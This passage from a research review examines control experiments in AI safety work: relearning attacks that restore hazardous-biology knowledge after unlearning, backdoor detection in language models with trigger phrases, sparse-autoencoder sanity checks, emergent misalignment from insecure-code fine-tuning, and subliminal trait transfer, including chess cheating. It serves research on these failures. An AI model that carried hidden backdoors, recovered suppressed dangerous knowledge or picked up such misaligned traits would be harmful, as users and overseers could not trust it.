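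They also rechecked the *BLUR* (2025) benchmark, whose results had suggested that relearning works best with text on the forgotten topic. The sets of text differed in size, so the model got more training steps on some than on others. With equal steps, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter about as well as descriptions of him did, and the filler could not have taught the model those answers. However, the test measured overlap with the original model's wording, so some of the recovery may be in phrasing rather than facts.

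An independent project, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuned unlearned models on school mathematics problems. This raised the WMDP-Bio score of an RMU model from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the 73.2% it scored before unlearning, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. For a model unlearned by another method, WMDP-Bio rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but general knowledge also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged this model so badly that fine-tuning may have just repaired its ability to answer questions.

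### Models trained without the knowledge

The ideal control for an unlearned model is a model trained from scratch on the same data minus the forget set. Many researchers define successful unlearning as matching this *retrained model*. Its accuracy before the attack is the accuracy to expect without the forget set, and its gain in accuracy after the same attack shows how much the attack teaches.

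In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten data. They tried to make a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. After unlearning, it recognized about 50% of them, roughly as many as the retrained model did. The team then fine-tuned both models on the retain set, which contained none of those pictures. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The retain set could not have taught the classifiers to recognize these pictures, so traces of them must have survived unlearning.

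The experiment had to use unusual pictures because a classifier trained without typical pictures of airplanes can still recognize them. On typical pictures, the retrained model therefore scores nearly 100% before any attack. An attack then has no room to improve the score, so the control cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from ordinary generalization.

For large language models, a retrained control is rarely affordable. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and each new forget set would need another run. Unlearning is meant to avoid that cost. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of methods and concluded that none produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

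Instead of paying to train their own control model, researchers can use existing models trained on filtered data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and released them. They trained one on all the data. For the others, they removed documents related to dangerous biology, and the stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

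The unfiltered and filtered models are unusually well matched, with the same design and nearly the same training. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a target topic, to the unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned it and the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken model quickly lost its protection, while the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change. The Wikipedia text therefore taught the filtered models nothing useful for the test, and the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken model had probably survived the circuit breaking.

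The filtered models also show how an attack can raise scores without recovering anything. O'Brien and colleagues optimized small changes to the models' internal activity on 32 questions. The changes were surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores, but not at raising scores when the models had to complete a statement without seeing the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues had warned about this artifact, and hidden knowledge is a much less likely explanation for the higher scores in filtered models. The filtered models held up better against an optimized prompt, but the prompt began as only 20 exclamation marks and went through 20 rounds of optimization, so the attack did not fully test whether a 100-token string can carry answers.

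A filtered model is still an imperfect substitute for a retrained one, because the filter works by topic and removes harmless biology along with the forget set. A model with less background in biology may learn less from the attack than an unlearned model would, and using it as a control would then underestimate how much the attack teaches. The filtered models are also most useful for testing unlearning on the unfiltered versions of the same models, because a Llama model differs from them in design, data and ability, any of which could change its response to an attack.

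### Relearning tests in 2026

Some recent evaluations still don't rule out the possibility that the attack taught the model the knowledge it seemed to recover. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method and tests it by fine-tuning on the forget set itself, then measuring how much forgotten knowledge returns. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the attacker trains on 40 of 400 forget-set examples, and the score covers all 400, including those 40. Such tests can compare how well two methods resist the same attack, but the size of the recovery doesn't show how much knowledge remained after unlearning.

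This kind of test is more informative with a reference model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also fine-tunes on the forget set, but it fine-tunes a retrained model as well as the unlearned ones. The proposed method resisted relearning better than several older methods but less well than the retrained model, so some of the forgotten knowledge, or something that makes it easier to learn, probably remained.

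*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adopts Deeb and Roger's test. It also compares methods at checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning, because a model that starts with a lower score has more to regain.

A small recovery after a relearning attack can mean that unlearning broke the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 checkpoints and measures how much unlearning had changed each one, both on the forgotten topic and in general. Two checkpoints that had changed mainly on the topic regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Those with large general changes regained little because unlearning had wrecked them. Without the general measure, a broken model would look like the most successful case of unlearning.

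*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) instead teaches the model the answers openly and measures how quickly it learns them. It compares facts the model had learned and then lost with facts it had never learned, after matching how much exposure the model had to each. In every run, the model relearned the lost facts faster than it learned the new ones.

The model might have relearned the lost facts faster only because it had practiced answering those questions. To test this, the researchers included a third group, where the model had first practiced the same questions with different answers. The model still relearned the lost facts faster than it learned this group, although part of that gap arose because the earlier wrong answers slowed learning. Wrong answers don't affect the comparison with facts the model had never learned, which it also learned more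 slowly than the lost facts. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a trace of the original answer had survived.

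## Do detection and interpretability tools stay silent where there is nothing to find?

Detection and interpretability tools often report findings where there is nothing to find, at least when researchers first check. Like an attack on an unlearned model, a tool for inspecting models can itself create the finding it reports. The absent-property control is a clean model for a backdoor detector and usually a network with random weights for an interpretability method.

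Each kind of checkpoint has a weakness. A clean model can closely resemble the suspect only if its developers trained it in a similar way. A random network has learned nothing, but it differs from a trained network in so many ways that a high reading on it can be hard to interpret.

### How clean models set a detector's threshold

A backdoor detector usually gives a model a score and flags the model if the score is above a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to score some clean models and use their highest score. If ten clean models score between 12 and 21, for example, the detector flags any suspect model that scores above 21.

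When the threshold is the highest score among ten clean models, none of the ten can exceed it, so the lack of alarms on them doesn't show that the detector works. A more useful measure is how often a new clean model would exceed the threshold. If the new model had the same kind of training as the ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to score highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 11. With 99 clean models the chance would be 1 in 100, and with only one it would be 1 in 2.

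This arithmetic fails when the new model's training is different. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found two clean models that raised false alarms for this reason. Khilar had fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities, and to answer correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored models also learned a trigger phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", that makes them agree with the user. The detector looks for signs of the phrase in the weights and never runs the suspect model:

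1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's weights. Both models must come from the same base model.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly this difference acts on the token in the early layers. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a word, the layers that read the word should have changed unusually much for it.
3. Make the same calculation for pairs of clean models. Express the suspect's result for each token as a number of standard deviations above the clean average for that token.
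4. Take the highest result as the suspect's score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score is above the highest score from a separate group of clean models.

Clean models are essential in step 3 because fine-tuned versions of the same base model have a lot in common. In step 2, largely the same tokens stood out in two unrelated clean models, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar ran the method on three trigger designs with and without step 3. The method identified one of the trigger's tokens every time with the step and never without it.

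The clean models in step 5 have to be different from those in step 3. The step 3 models define what counts as normal, so they would tend to look more normal than a new clean model, and reusing them would make the threshold too low.

With this threshold, the detector caught every backdoor in the study. Khilar then tried it on clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Two of them scored above the threshold, at 1.06 and 1.05 times its value. The published false-positive rate didn't apply to these two because it was measured only on models trained with one recipe.

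The subtraction in step 1 probably causes this. Two clean models trained with the same recipe differ from the base model in similar ways, and much of that shared difference cancels out. A model trained at a quarter of the rate changes much less, so most of the other model's change is left over and looks abnormal. Khilar gives a similar explanation for false readings in layers that an attacker has left untrained.

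Khilar's correction rescales each model's changes to the typical size among clean models before subtracting. This reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. Raising the threshold by 7% would also have removed the two false alarms, but it would not have addressed their cause, as rescaling does, so a model trained at an even lower rate might have exceeded the new threshold too.

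Six clean models is a small sample, and it includes the two that prompted the correction. Other differences in training could still cause false alarms, and it is hard to guess which ones matter. The clean models didn't need to share the suspect model's task for naming the trigger. For one of the base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold came from a single clean model, so a new clean model would have about an even chance of exceeding it.

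A model that once had a backdoor is a risky choice of clean model. In the study, Khilar tried to disguise the backdoor in one Qwen model by training the model further. The backdoor stopped working, but the method still ranked one of the trigger's tokens first. An auditor looking for danger would consider an alarm on this model false, even though it would correctly indicate tampering.

Researchers can also set a detector's threshold using clean prompts instead of clean models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict many words in parallel. Its detector scores each token in a prompt by how strongly the token affects the answer and how poorly it fits its context. The detector caught 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

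This threshold comes from the suspect model itself, so differences between that model's training and other models' training can't distort it. But the 5% is a share of prompts, not models. A model with no backdoor would also exceed its own threshold on about 5% of clean prompts, so an occasional alarm is weak evidence of a backdoor. To find out how often the method would wrongly flag a model as backdoored, researchers would still have to run it on models without backdoors.

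### Test models that are too easy to recognize

A detector also needs positive controls. Researchers usually make them by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples to plant a behavior. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this can make the planted behavior unrealistically easy to identify.

One study compared 33 deliberately altered models with their original versions. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a strong preference for cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each pair on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens.

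That average contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning. When the researchers added it to a model's activity as the model wrote, the output resembled the training data. One model, which had learned false facts about baking, responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about a method for baking cakes.

The researchers also asked an AI agent to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. When the agent had access to these differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. The best agent without the differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

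Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a theme, so a model can reduce its training error by keeping that theme active constantly. Adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts of each, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. However, one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when the extra text was added, so there was less to detect.

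Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A tool that easily identifies these test models may therefore do much worse on a behavior a model picked up during ordinary training.

A detector could also flag every altered model and no ordinary clean ones just by recognizing narrow fine-tuning. The clean models therefore need equally narrow but harmless fine-tuning.

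Khilar's experiment meets this standard better than most. The clean models learned the same narrow task as the backdoored ones. The backdoored models were also trained on decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. If the method only detected that some opening phrases were special, it would often have output a word that appears only in a decoy. But the trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples, and a real attacker might use it far less often.

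### Untrained networks as controls

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied the random-weight control to *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input, such as an image, that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), these tests showed that a saliency map can be independent of the model. A map that looks the same after randomization may only outline whatever is in the picture, and it can't show what the network has learned.

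*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a control for *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the network may represent the property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. The control trains a probe on the same network's activity but with arbitrary labels. A probe that does almost as well on these labels is probably learning much of the task itself. Researchers call the difference between its scores on the real and arbitrary labels *selectivity*.

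Many researchers now use a newer tool, the *sparse autoencoder*. A network's activity at each token is a long list of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the original network uses.

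Researchers often have tens of thousands of features to interpret, so they have automated the work with a language model. The model reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge whether marked words in new passages activate the feature. If its judgments are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what the network has learned. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's *embedding*,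 the vector that represents it at the input, with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

The table gives the results for the largest model, from 100 features per autoencoder:

| Version of the network | Has learned weights? | Same vector for a token each time? | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Yes | Yes | High |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Embeddings only | Yes | Similar to trained |
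| Random weights and embeddings | No | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Original weights from before training | No | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Trained weights, noise as input | Yes | No | Near chance |

Scores were thus high without any learning, as long as each token had a consistent vector. The version with noise shows that the scoring procedure can return a low score. It doesn't show that learned weights contribute nothing, since a trained network can't do much of what it has learned when its input is noise.

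In smaller models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer language models. In the other, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, may not correspond to any particular token, so a random network is less likely to produce a feature for it.

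### What a high score on a random network means

A random network that receives real text does contain patterns for the autoencoder to find. The word "trainers" produces similar activity each time it appears, because the random layers transform the same vector in a similar way. The autoencoder can learn a feature for that activity, and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be representing this simple structure faithfully.

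The high score is therefore an artifact only if researchers use it as evidence of learned computation. It may still accurately show that a feature responds to something a person can describe, so the random network is a negative control only for the claim about learned computation.

Networks with similar averages can also have different features. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer depth. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these still had accurate explanations, including one that responded to phrases about economic development and business. The random networks had no comparable group of features.

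So the autoencoder did find different features in the trained network, but the average score did not reflect the difference. The control is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and recommend using random baselines together with measures of how abstract the features are.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder and left the trained networks, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, unchanged. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which determines which features are active, and a *decoder*, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the network's activity. The researchers made three weakened versions: one with a fixed random encoder, one with a fixed random decoder, and one whose decoder could change but had to stay close to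 its random starting point. They trained the remaining parts as usual.

Their headline figures compare these baselines with fully trained autoencoders:

- On automated explanations, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90.
- On predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a few features, they scored 0.69 and 0.72.
- On causal editing, they scored 0.73 and 0.72. An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still states that people in Paris speak French.

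The word "random" is somewhat misleading here, because on most measures the closest match came from the decoder that could still change. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a component of 0.6 in a new direction. The activity in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning.

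The results were less striking when the decoder was completely frozen. The autoencoder reconstructed 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained one, and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, compared with a little over 0.7. It matched the trained autoencoder only on concept prediction, where both scored 0.70 in one comparison. That test picks the most promising feature out of more than 73,000, so some random feature is likely to track sentiment fairly well by luck.

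Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, which I think is the more convincing part. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and checked whether autoencoders could find them. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of those three found only 3. The fourth design found 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

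When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best design found 43% of the features, and the others found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well from the wrong features, although real features are probably correlated with each other and these were not.

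Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. A fully trained autoencoder that clearly beat both a random network and a frozen tool would be much better evidence that its features reflect something the network had learned. Even then, average scores would not show that any particular feature means what its label suggests.

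### When a test rejects every null

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what remains uncertain after a test has passed its negative controls. It includes one test that fails its controls and one that passes.

Researchers often compare two networks' internal activity with a similarity measure called linear CKA when testing whether a mapping translates one into the other. This test fails because the CKA score does not depend on the mapping. Randomly rotating a mapping destroyed the translation but left the CKA score unchanged. An acceptance rule that relied partly on CKA approved 12 of 20 invalid mappings. A stricter test changed the activity in one network, used the mapping to carry the change into the other network, and checked whether it had the same effect there. It rejected all 20 invalid mappings and accepted the genuine mapping in all four setups.

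The test that passed concerns the labels on sparse autoencoder features. Researchers may label a feature with a certain word if the feature is active unusually often just before that word. This overrepresentation is called *enrichment*, and the test accepted a feature if the word was more than four times as frequent as normal just after the feature was active. The researchers tried four kinds of fake feature on each of four model layers, and the test rejected all 16. The fakes were a random direction, a feature with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active.

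They then checked whether the accepted labels correctly described what the features do. They took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and *ablated* them one at a time, removing each feature's contribution from the network's activity. If a feature helps the model predict its word, ablating it should worsen predictions of that word more than it affects other predictions.

Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and suitable controls, which were features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Ablation supported the label for 45% of the 405. Ablating the controls had the required effect on the original feature's word in only 0.5% of cases. Enrichment is therefore informative, because a strongly enriched feature was about 90 times as likely to pass as a matched control, but more than half of the accepted features still failed the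 ablation test.

A failure could mean that the label is wrong or that ablation missed a real effect. To measure how often ablation misses, the researchers ablated directions that, by their calculations, should affect a given word. On the two layers of the larger model, these positive controls often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. On the two layers of the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls but supported only 40% of the enriched features.

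Low sensitivity therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the failures on the smaller model. But the positive controls were directions chosen for their effect on the word, and ablation may miss weaker effects more often. The result also depends on the intervention. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, the labels passed 65% of the time, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

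The enrichment test easily rejected every fake feature because even the noisy copies had lost most of the original features' enrichment. A harder fake would be a feature that is strongly enriched for a word but has no effect on predictions of that word. The test would accept that feature because the test doesn't measure effects.

### A reference within the same trained network

Interventions can also exaggerate what a network does. A common technique, *activation patching*, copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and measures how much the answer changes. Suppose a model reads a positive film review and predicts "great". Researchers copy in activity from the model's run on a negative review and measure how far the prediction moves toward "terrible". A large change suggests that the copied activity carries the sentiment.

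Researchers can copy the whole state at some point in the network or only part of it. *Distributed alignment search* learns which part to copy, usually by training for the desired change in the answer. On the CausalGym benchmark, its typical score was two to three times that of copying the whole state, which is odd because the whole state contains the part.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain it with simple addition. If a state consists of parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. Suppose that copying one part moves the answer 3 units toward "terrible" and copying the rest moves it 2 units back. Copying the whole state then moves it only about 1 unit toward "terrible". Training that rewards a large effect will therefore tend to select the first part and leave out those that move the answer back.

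In real models, the learned part has a much larger effect than the whole state. In one film review example, the researchers copied the state at the verb in a middle layer of a small Qwen model. The whole state moved the answer by 9% of the change that came from swapping the entire review, and the learned part moved it by 86%. Across six small models, the learned part had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations they tested.

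Some of those locations come close to having nothing to find. At 4,630 of them, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also allowed it to act in combination with another part of the sentence. The learned method still reported a significant effect beyond the whole state's at 4,300 of these. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the input.

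An untrained network would not be an adequate control for this problem. It can show whether training makes the effects larger overall, but not how much of the effect at one location comes from the trained network rather than from the method's search for a large effect. Arbitrary labels have a similar limitation, because they provide one correction for a whole task, but they do help somewhat. On CausalGym, the learned method's selectivity was typically higher than that of the whole state for only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

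Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose comparing against the effect of copying the whole state at the same location in the same trained network. Copying involves no learning, so it can't favor a part with an unusually large effect. When they trained the learned method to match this reference instead of to change the answer, most of its excess disappeared, though that is partly what we would expect from the new target. A better check uses a direction that was not trained for its effect, the average difference between the two kinds of input. On the tasks where they could make the comparison, this direction's total effect was 0.88 times that of the whole state.

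The reference measures only a net effect, so it would miss two real contributions that cancel out. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect anyway. The excess effect of the learned part is also real, because the answer does move further when researchers copy that part. It shows what an intervention can make the network do, which may be useful to someone who wants to steer the model. But where the whole state has no effect and a learned part does, they advise against treating the learned part's effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

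## Which part of fine-tuning causes a new behavior?

Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside a model and can change how the model behaves on subjects absent from the training data. The cause could be the content of the examples, their format, the way users phrased the requests, or the amount of training. To find out which, researchers train copies of one model on datasets that differ in a single respect, or train different models on the same dataset.

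### Insecure code and three control models

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

A judge model decided whether each answer was coherent and whether it was misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

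Betley and colleagues trained three control models, each of which keeps a rival cause and removes the claimed one:

- The *secure* model learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. If any narrow training on code causes misalignment, this model should show it too.
- The *educational* model learned from the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. If the code itself is the cause, this model should be misaligned.
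- The *jailbroken* model learned to comply with harmful requests. If the insecure-code model had merely lost its habit of refusing, the two should behave alike.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neither the secure nor the educational model became broadly misaligned. The jailbroken model accepted harmful requests more readily than the insecure-code model, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

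In GPT-4o, neither code training, insecure code, nor the loss of refusals was enough to produce the effect, though any of them might contribute to it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had learned from the intent its training examples implied, because an assistant looks malicious when it slips flaws into code without saying so, but not when it supplies them for a class.

### How well the secure-code control holds up

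Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the secure-code comparison in four model families. They scored answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
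| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not lower the scores of the two GPT models, but it lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, about a third of the 32-point drop after fine-tuning on insecure code. A researcher who compared only the original Qwen model with the one trained on insecure code would attribute the whole drop to the code being insecure.

Schreiber and Goldstein therefore define emergent misalignment as the difference between the insecure and secure models. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, training each twice. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed a significant difference both times. Three others showed it once.

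They also compared checkpoints from within each training run. After 8 of 40 steps, the largest model had learned at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, but its alignment was not yet significantly worse than that of its secure twin. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had acquired at least 90% of the skill before the misalignment became significant. Learning to write insecure code is therefore probably not enough to cause misalignment, and continued training on it matters too.

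Similar controls have given the same result for other harmful datasets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. The control models hardly changed, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the misalignment.

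Insecure code was one of the weaker datasets in that study. Averaged over the models, it produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but broader tests found more discriminatory answers. So the eight questions can miss a change in behavior, including in a control model that appears clean on them.

### Does a harmless purpose remove the effect?

The educational control has fared worse. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the original educational dataset seven times, and these models again gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers added text to each question that resembled the training requests, mentioning a class and saying that the answer was for legitimate purposes, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. One model, asked about gender roles, said that women belong in the kitchen.

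Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone did not cause the behavior. GPT-4o showed the effect at a rate of only 0.3%. The original conclusion still holds, but only for ordinary questions. In GPT-4.1, the model still learned the bad behavior when the training data stated a harmless purpose, but the behavior did not spread everywhere.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a harmless purpose did not reduce misalignment in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while versions trained on insecure code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. If intent were the main cause, the educational versions should have given fewer misaligned answers.

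Nadaf found a trace of the expected difference at the first training step. Insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational request did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two datasets had in common.

This is a poor test of the explanation for GPT-4o, because the 14-billion-parameter model may never have shown the original effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect below 200 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on data with no harmful content can also produce misaligned answers a few percent of the time. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular artistic tastes and, separately, on harmless toilet-themed answers. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 5.88% and 4.52% of the time.

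Gupta and colleagues also rescored the same set of answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. So a difference of three percentage points between two control models means little unless the same judge scored both.

### Did the model only lose its restraints?

The jailbroken model tests a narrow version of the idea that fine-tuning removes restraints. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for a broader version, in which fine-tuning broke the controls that developers had added to the underlying text predictor, and the predictor returned to its default behavior.

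In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to an absent-rival control. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so fine-tuning could not remove it. Before fine-tuning, the model had a misalignment score of 7%, which came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

The researchers then fine-tuned it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. It became broadly misaligned, about as much as ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require a loss of refusals, at least when bad advice is the cause.

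This test does not rule out the broader version, because the model still had other training that made it a helpful assistant. A closer test is Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment on the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which lacks the chat version's later training. On a ten-point scale, the gap between its insecure and secure copies was 1.3 points in one run and 2.3 in the other, and only the second was significant. The chat version's gaps were larger, at 3.1 and 4.4, which fits the idea that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training. But if the base model's effect is real, erosion cannot fully explain the behavior.

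### A trait hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied a behavior that seems to have no source in the training data. They told a *teacher* model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a *student* with the same base model on the rest. The student was not told that it loved owls, but it began to name owls as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*.

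The first rival explanation is that any training on such data changes the student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls*, using traits more complicated than a love of owls. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to count letters. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved at this task from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%.

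In another experiment, the researchers pushed a teacher model's internal activity in a direction that made it cheat at chess, then trained student models on numbers it generated. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers pushed in random directions as a sham intervention, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. The trait therefore came from something specific to the cheating teacher's output.

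The second rival explanation is that the filter missed some readable form of the trait in the output. If so, a student built on a different base model should be able to learn the trait from the same data. According to *Beyond Owls*, Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass between different bases, for instance from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer had said that these two share an *initialization*, the random weights from which training starts.

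Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point would help. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights and that a small change *v* then turns one copy into the teacher. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jv*. One small training step toward the teacher's output, using squared error, changes the student's weights by a small multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jv*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is proportional to

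*v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jv* = |*Jv*|²,

which cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so this guarantee disappears.

### Later evidence of transfer between models

Changing the base model changes many things at once. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated some of them by using small models whose developers had varied the initialization, the training text or the order of that text. Each student had a control that learned from the numbers of a teacher with no preference. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students:

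| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
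| OLMo, different initialization, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Between Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

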